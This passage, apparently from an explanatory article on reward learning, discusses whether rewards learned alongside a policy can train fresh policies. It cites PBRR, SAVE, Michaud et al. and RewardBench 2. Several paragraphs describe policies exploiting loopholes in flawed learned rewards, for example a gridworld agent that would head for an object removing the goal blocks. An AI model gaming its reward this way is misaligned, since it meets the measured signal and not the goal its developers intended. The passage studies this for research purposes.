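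The PBRR researchers recommend training a new policy for as many steps as PBRR used during the repair. This is a form of early stopping, and it may not work with a stronger algorithm, which could find the same flaw in fewer steps. The handwritten reward may have helped PBRR pass the retraining test, because it gives sensible scores in situations that no comparison covers. But the researchers trained new policies only on PBRR's rewards, so we can't tell whether rewards learned from scratch would have done worse.

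Among language models, SAVE's finished reward model also passed, since the fresh policy trained on it did slightly better than the first one.

### Why cheaper checks aren't enough

Retraining requires a full extra training run. Checking the reward's accuracy instead is more convenient but can be misleading. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes an experiment that alternated between updating the reward and the policy 50 times, adding comparisons with the latest policy's behaviour each time. The reward's test error was very low, but the policy still performed badly.

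A learned reward can look wrong on inspection and still train a good policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a reward network directly to the true reward in a gridworld where an agent must reach a goal block. The network learned to give 1 point whenever no goal block was visible, which worked because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. In a version with two goal blocks, the network's scores were badly wrong, yet policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward.

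Passing the retraining test shows only that a reward works in the environment used for the test. Michaud and colleagues point out that if their grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on their learned reward would go straight to it.

### Does this matter if only the policy is deployed?

If developers release the policy and discard the reward, it may not matter that the reward can't train a new policy. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably in its exact training environment. In HalfCheetah, requiring a reusable reward would have meant choosing a worse policy. The Atari results also suggest that when a reward has loopholes, continued labelling can protect the policy even if the reward never becomes safe to freeze.

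McKinney and colleagues reply that such a method shouldn't be called reward learning, because the reward is only an aid to training the policy. That is mostly an argument about names. Their stronger, practical argument is that developers may want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of model.

A learned reward can be hard to reuse even when it wasn't trained jointly with a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that language-model policies did significantly worse when their reward model was built on a different base model from their own or trained on different prompts.

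A reward can also help people understand a policy. Michaud and colleagues argue that a capable system's objective may be much simpler than its behaviour, so auditors might learn more from studying the reward. That works only if the final reward describes what the policy learned to do. In the straight-line example, an auditor would conclude from the final reward that the policy's objective is ever longer answers, when the policy has settled near the best length.

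The problem is less serious for developers who restart the policy in every round, because they train the policy they release from a fresh start on a frozen reward. With language models, that start is usually a capable model, so the reward doesn't have to guide it from random behaviour. Interleaved training doesn't test whether the reward can train a new policy, so developers who want to keep a reward from an interleaved run would have to train another policy on it and pay people to judge the results.
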